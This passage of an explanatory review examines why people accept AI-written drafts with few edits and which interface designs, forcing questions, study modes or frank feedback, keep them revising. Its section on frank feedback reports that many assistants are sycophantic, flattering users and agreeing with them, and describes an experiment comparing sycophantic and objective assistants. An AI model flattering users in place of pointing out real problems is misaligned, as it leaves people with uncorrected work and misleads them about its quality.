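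Experienced users may revise less because they trust AI more, or because they are better at getting a draft they like. The researchers found no obvious difference in how sophisticated the prompts were, which is some evidence against the second explanation. People also rated their familiarity after the writing task, so relying heavily on the assistant may have made some of them feel more familiar with it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, the study of people editing scientific abstracts, found that prior experience with AI tools made no detectable difference to how much they changed. People with doctorates did edit the AI-written abstracts more, so knowing the subject or the type of writing may encourage revision more than knowing the tool does.

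Heavy adopters generally felt in control of the result, as did the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed. The heavy adopters described adapting the AI's text to their taste or making it sound more like them, but their texts still resembled one another. Feeling in control is therefore not good evidence of independence, and neither is a long exchange of prompts.

### Better drafts, fewer edits

People also revise less when there is less to fix. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* tested this with audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind and partially sighted viewers what is happening on screen. Thirty people with no experience of this work each described five videos of about two minutes. They wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four videos, two weak and two better. The weak drafts came from a simple request to describe the scene, and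 the better ones from a system that also used professional guidelines, the dialogue and earlier scenes.

| | From scratch | Weak draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Clips deleted per video | — | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per video | — | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Share of the AI draft kept | — | 67% | 93% |

(A clip is one passage of narration. The share kept is a combined score for wording, timing and playback. People wrote from scratch only for the two easier cooking videos, but on those videos, too, the better drafts took less than half as long as the weak ones.)

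A fixed habit of accepting whatever AI produces can't explain why the same person keeps 67% of one draft and 93% of another. The extra revision of the weak drafts doesn't mean that people thought harder about them either, since much of it was tidying up. About 83% of the clips they deleted from those drafts repeated something in a nearby clip, and a single video accounted for 64% of the deletions.

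Tidying may have distracted people from more important problems. Both drafts for one cooking video left out an instruction, shown prominently on screen, to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it, compared with five of the eight who had the better draft and one of the six who had the weak draft. The numbers are small and the researchers picked out this example, but it fits the idea that people overlook what a draft omits, especially if they have a lot else to correct.

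People also missed subtle errors in the better drafts. In an origami video, the AI draft gave the turn of the paper as 45 degrees instead of 90. Only one of 13 people corrected it, although participants did fix a more obvious mistake about the direction of a fold. In a neuroscience video, a draft gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a nerve cell, and only two of 15 people changed that description. The researchers didn't test the finished descriptions on blind viewers, so we don't know how much these errors would have mattered, but someone who can't see the paper would have little chance of spotting the wrong angle.

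Keeping 93% of a good draft was therefore mostly sensible and saved a lot of time, but it still involved some over-reliance. As assistants improve, people may well edit less even if they check just as carefully.

### Knowing who wrote the draft

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* tested whether people edit differently when they know that a draft came from AI. The 297 participants, most of them students with a background in computer science, each edited three abstracts. Some edited the published abstracts of research papers, and others edited GPT-4o's versions. Half learned whether a person or AI had written the text. Participants could earn $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their edited abstracts, chosen at random.

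| Abstract and information given | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 210 | 77.3% |

The paper's figures don't support very well its conclusion that beliefs about AI authorship, rather than objective quality, drove much of the editing. People who were told that AI had written an abstract edited it slightly less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disclosure had a clearer effect on human-written abstracts, which people edited less when told that a person had written them, perhaps out of deference. But that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the test overstated the evidence by treating each person's three abstracts as independent.

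The gap in editing between AI and human abstracts was largest when nobody had been told the source, so the text itself probably caused much of it. People rated the AI's abstracts as more readable, and they edited abstracts less when they found them readable. They might also have guessed the source. Those who said they could usually recognise AI writing edited the AI's abstracts more, but that difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for confidence, readability, gender and education.

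More editing didn't clearly improve the abstracts in this experiment. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, so people who were given the published abstract could have matched it exactly by changing nothing. But those who didn't know its source changed about 310 characters. The group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate, although the differences between groups may be due to chance.

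Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) later analysed the edits from the same experiment in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They used keystroke records from 869 editing sessions to score the abstracts before and after each burst of changes, on properties such as sentence structure and coherence. Weaker text improved more, and the strongest text tended to get worse, though some drift towards the average is to be expected, as with the law students' memos. The starting score explained about 8.5% of the variation in how much a score changed, while who had written the text explained only 0.4%.

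Disclosure seemed to affect how more educated people edited. Among those with a master's degree or higher, learning that AI had written the abstract lowered the share of edits that restructured the text by 16 percentage points and raised the share that replaced words or phrases by 19 points. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma against AI writing, but people who knew the source may instead have looked for typical AI phrases. Either way, labeling a draft as AI-written may lead people to change its wording without questioning the argument or its order.

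### How much the task matters

The two writing trials also suggest that people treat drafts differently depending on the task. Story writers asked for edits in 38% of their requests to the assistant and for drafts in 30%, while pitch writers asked for edits in only 7% and for drafts in 60%. The pitch writers were given the camera's features and had to fit the pitch into about 100 words, so they had less to form opinions about. But they also had only nine minutes instead of 20 and no separate time to plan, so the type of writing may not fully explain the difference. The housing charity manager's quarterly report is probably more like the pitch, since it is short, has a conventional form and starts from figures she supplies.

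Draft quality is the best predictor of how much people will revise, because the same people edited far less when they had a better draft. A reward for originality also clearly affected the pitches, though it is uncertain how far that would apply to ordinary work. Knowing the draft's source and having experience with AI had weaker or less consistent effects. But none of these factors reliably predicts whether a person will catch a subtle error. Most people failed to correct the 45-degree turn, even though they had a good draft and only a short text to check.

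## What can assistants and their interfaces do to keep people revising?

An interface can make a draft slightly harder to accept, and an assistant can criticise a user's work instead of praising it. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly in single sessions. The better ones led people to reject more bad suggestions, but there is little evidence so far that the finished work improved.

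### Making people think before they accept

Friction is a deliberate step or pause that makes a person think before accepting AI output. Much of the research on it goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which borrowed the idea of a "cognitive forcing function" from medicine. Doctors use methods such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a quick judgement before they act on it.

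The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
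|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | — | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so we can infer from the figures that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. People using the forcing designs seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad advice.

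Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But the average ratings were close. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The small differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently could be due to chance.

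The researchers also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, but that depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of right ingredients rose by nearly as much among other people (from 9% to 26%) as among those who enjoy hard thinking (from 8% to 29%). When an answer also had to include the best replacement, only those who enjoy hard thinking gained clearly (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the rest).

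In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied a task much closer to reviewing a draft than choosing an ingredient from a list is. Students on a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers designed four of the eight to be flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

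In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision:

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Right decisions overall | 58% | about 73% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, for students who didn't accept all eight | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

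Having to give reasons made students better at telling good suggestions from bad, though the small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance. Deciding on each suggestion separately did little by itself. Among students who did this without giving reasons, 31% accepted everything, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept the whole list at once.

The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. Writing them takes time, and being asked for them may hint that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues reply that general suspicion should also have made students reject more of the sound suggestions, which didn't happen. But a hint could have made students look more closely, which would help them tell sound suggestions from unsound ones.

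Many students gave superficial reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with reasons such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". The most common reason for rejecting the false theory was that it contradicted the student's argument or was irrelevant to it. Twenty-four students gave that reason, 18 of them with no other, while only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. Students who reject a made-up source because it contradicts their argument might well accept one that supports it.

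The experiment also doesn't show whether the proposals got better, because the researchers didn't measure their quality. The students chose which changes to make, but GPT-4.1 rewrote the text.

Friction can also direct users' attention to how the assistant approached the task. Some assistants show a plan of the steps they will follow to produce a draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with such an assistant. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

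The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions brought no clear advantage and may have done harm. Yet people found the what-if questions more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which kind of friction to use.

Each of these experiments was too short to show whether friction keeps working. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more permission requests, and a student who has to justify her hundredth suggestion may well type "worth adding" without reading the suggestion. Lighter friction, such as Atlassian's "Early Draft" label, takes less time but could lose its effect in the same way.

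### Leaving part of the work to the writer

Designers can also leave some of the writing to the user, so that she can't accept a whole draft at once. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes two designs for revising a text. In the first, the user writes the assistant's reply herself, a few words at a time, by choosing suggested phrases, as on a phone keyboard, or typing her own. In the second, the assistant highlights words she might change. Pointing at one shows a hint of an alternative, but she has to make the edit herself.

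They imagine an editor improving an encyclopedia entry about a book. She asks for something engaging and gets the suggestions "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". Seeing three exaggerations side by side makes her stop and work out what is actually interesting about the book. If just one had appeared in a finished draft, she might have let it pass.

Arnold and Kim suggest a way to measure how much an interface demands of its user:

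amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A chatbot that turns a one-line request into a full report has a high ratio, and the two proposed designs aim for a low one. Someone who chooses freely among three equally likely phrases supplies about 1.6 bits each time (log₂ 3), so 200 choices supply about 317 bits. But someone who always taps the first button supplies almost none, because the taps are predictable. The ratio therefore depends on how people use an interface as well as on its design, and Arnold and Kim acknowledge that users could still accept phrases rapidly without thinking.

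Neither design has had a proper trial. The researchers and a few other people tried them informally and found them useful for trimming and clarifying sentences. They did not find them useful for larger changes, because both designs focus attention on one phrase at a time. The housing charity manager could use either one and still end up with a well-worded report that leaves out a district. Choosing phrases may not protect a writer's own ideas either, since Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions influenced which topics people wrote about.

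A more familiar design, used in ChatGPT's Canvas, puts an editor beside the chat so that the user and the AI can change the same document while discussing it. *Beyond chat*, by Ocampo, Bown and Grace, compared an early version of this design with an ordinary chatbot at a Sydney museum in 2023. The researchers asked 23 visitors to write a very short science fiction story, 11 with the editor and chat and 12 with chat alone.

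Visitors with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words and less likely to say that the AI had done most of the work. However, the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers relied on what visitors reported instead of measuring how much they wrote.

In a second study, 25 people used an improved version, with no comparison group. Most enjoyed it, but several couldn't tell what the AI had changed. Someone who asks for a grammar fix and gets back text with no changes marked has to reread all of it to check that the meaning is the same. Highlighting the AI's edits, as one participant suggested, seems an obvious improvement. Two people who said the AI had done most of the work also said the editor made no difference to them, so an editor probably won't help people who don't want to revise.

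Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried to reduce reliance without interrupting the writing. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. One group first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it placed on family, work and religion. The charts were based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions.

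On average, 24% of that group's text came from the AI, compared with 36% for people who saw no charts. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing the charts, and one of them saw its own answers beside the AI's. Neither group used clearly less AI text than people who saw no charts. The paper's headline 20% reduction is an average across all three groups that saw the charts.

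The evidence for the one clear reduction is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated each person's two pieces as independent. If people relied on the AI about equally in both, the result would no longer meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

People who use less AI text aren't necessarily judging it better. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so people may just have become warier of the AI in general. The personal pieces contained more individual stories and details when people had seen the charts first. But the requests for leave were mostly vague in every group, and the manager's quarterly report is probably more like a request for leave than an essay about a favourite food.

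### Frank feedback

An assistant's feedback may also affect how much people revise. Many assistants are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them when criticism would be more useful. A writer who gets only praise for a draft has little reason to change it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the effect of different kinds of feedback on 198 people. Each person wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They typed a first draft alone, asked an AI for feedback at least twice and then revised the email themselves. The researchers told the AI not to write or rewrite anything, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of it:

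| Version of the assistant | Average words added | Average gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: judges claims on their merits and disagrees where appropriate | 14.65 | 0.337 |
| Ordinary: no special instructions about its manner | 8.88 | 0.285 |
| Mildly sycophantic: supportive, with gentle criticism | 6.69 | 0.316 |
| Strongly sycophantic: puts agreement first | 8.78 | 0.239 |

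People with the objective assistant added the most words, although only the difference from the mildly sycophantic version was statistically significant. The four groups didn't differ detectably in how much they edited overall.

Naveed and Fain also found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails, as graded by another AI model. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, they estimate that users of the objective assistant scored 0.03 points higher than users of the ordinary one, with a plausible range from 0.13 lower to 0.18 higher. A large benefit therefore looks unlikely for short emails like these. But a complaint about headphones leaves little room for improvement, and frank criticism might help more with a report that has a weak argument. The participants also started from their own drafts, so the experiment doesn't show whether frank feedback would make people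 revise an AI draft.

Users may not welcome an assistant that challenges them. In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others. Its instructions may have affected its tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people might prefer a warmer critic. Still, a company that adjusts its assistant to raise users' ratings could make it less likely to point out problems with their work.

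### Developers' policies and study modes

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to avoid encouraging excessive reliance on itself when that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Their test is whether the person would "endorse on reflection" the way they rely on it. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The same reliance may not pass the test if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it would be bad for them.

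By that test, Claude can draft the manager's quarterly report if she would still be happy with the arrangement after thinking about it. A trainee who has said she wants to learn to write one should get a different kind of help.

The test is less useful for errors, since nobody would endorse sending out a wrong total. The document's guidance on users' deeper goals is more relevant there. For example, when a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, the guidance advises Claude to point out any others it notices. For a draft, this would mean warning the manager that the March figures look incomplete, even if she had asked only for a warmer tone.

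Askell and colleagues treat unhelpfulness as a real downside and warn against paternalism, so they give Claude no general permission to hold back a draft for the user's own good. They also acknowledge that Claude doesn't always behave as they intend.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company also trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment. Emotional attachment is a different problem from over-reliance on drafts, because someone who feels no attachment to ChatGPT can still send a report it wrote without reading it.

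Companies have also built study modes, which guide a learner with questions and hints instead of giving a finished answer right away. A trainee who asks for a budget forecast might first be asked which costs rise with demand, and then get comments on her own attempt. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a tutor that worked on a similar principle avoided the plain chatbot's harm to test scores, but the trial was in school mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about writing.

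Naveed and Fain's email experiment is closer to a study mode for writing, because the assistant could only give feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average between the first and last drafts. But every group received feedback, so the improvement may have come partly from having a second attempt. The researchers also didn't test whether people wrote better emails later without help.

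### When is friction worth the time?

Friction takes time from people who may not have asked for it. The manager wanted a report, and she may know better than a software designer whether it needs a careful check. If an assistant makes her answer six questions before she can see the draft, she may switch to one that shows it right away.

Tao and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of the cost. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who had to give reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion. The time needed to prevent one flawed suggestion from getting through is then:

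extra time per suggestion ÷ (share of suggestions that are flawed × fall in acceptance of flawed ones)

| Share of suggestions that are flawed | Calculation | Time to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 22 ÷ (0.50 × 0.24) | about 3 minutes |
| 10% | 22 ÷ (0.10 × 0.24) | about 15 minutes |
| 2% | 22 ÷ (0.02 × 0.24) | about 76 minutes |

It is worth spending three minutes to avoid a false reference. Seventy-six minutes is far too long to spend avoiding an awkward paragraph, though it could be justified for a wrong prescription. The calculation assumes that giving reasons works as well when flaws are rare as when they are common, which is probably optimistic.

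Designers could reserve friction for high-stakes work, for people who want to learn, and for passages where the assistant is unsure. But the assistant would then have to recognise those cases, or somebody would have to identify them in advance.

An assistant can't easily judge the stakes from a prompt. A request for two pages on last quarter's enquiries looks the same whether the trustees will file the report or use it to decide which office to close. The organisation often knows more about the stakes. A hospital, for example, could require staff to give a reason for accepting any draft that mentions a drug dose, so the AI wouldn't have to judge how serious each case is. The rule would also interrupt some routine messages, but the hospital could weigh those interruptions against the harm from a missed error.

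Learning goals are hard to infer too, because a trainee and an experienced manager may type the same request. If the assistant guesses wrong, it will either quiz the manager about something she already knows or do the trainee's practice for her. A learner can state her goal, and a school can turn on a study mode, but neither helps a person who hasn't noticed that she has stopped learning.

An assistant could mark the sentences it is least sure of, but this may not help. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the designs without forcing showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and the researchers detected no improvement in people's performance over an explanation alone.

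Marking doubtful sentences could even backfire. In the breast-screening study, readers looked less at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of the errors in an ordinary draft. When the assistant marks doubtful sentences, she catches 60% of the errors in marked sentences but only 10% of the others. If the marks cover a share *m* of all errors, the share she catches is:

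0.60*m* + 0.10(1 − *m*)

In a made-up example, an assistant marks parts of a draft for a user to check. She catches 40% of the errors if the marks cover 60% of them, but only 25% if they cover 30%. The marks help her only if they cover more than 40% of the errors. The same problem arises whenever people check the unmarked parts less carefully.

Marks also can't flag omissions, because there is no sentence to mark. A question about assumptions, the kind of friction that worked best in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, could help. The assistant can ask the manager whether her figures cover every district without knowing that one is missing. If she isn't sure, she has a reason to open the spreadsheet.
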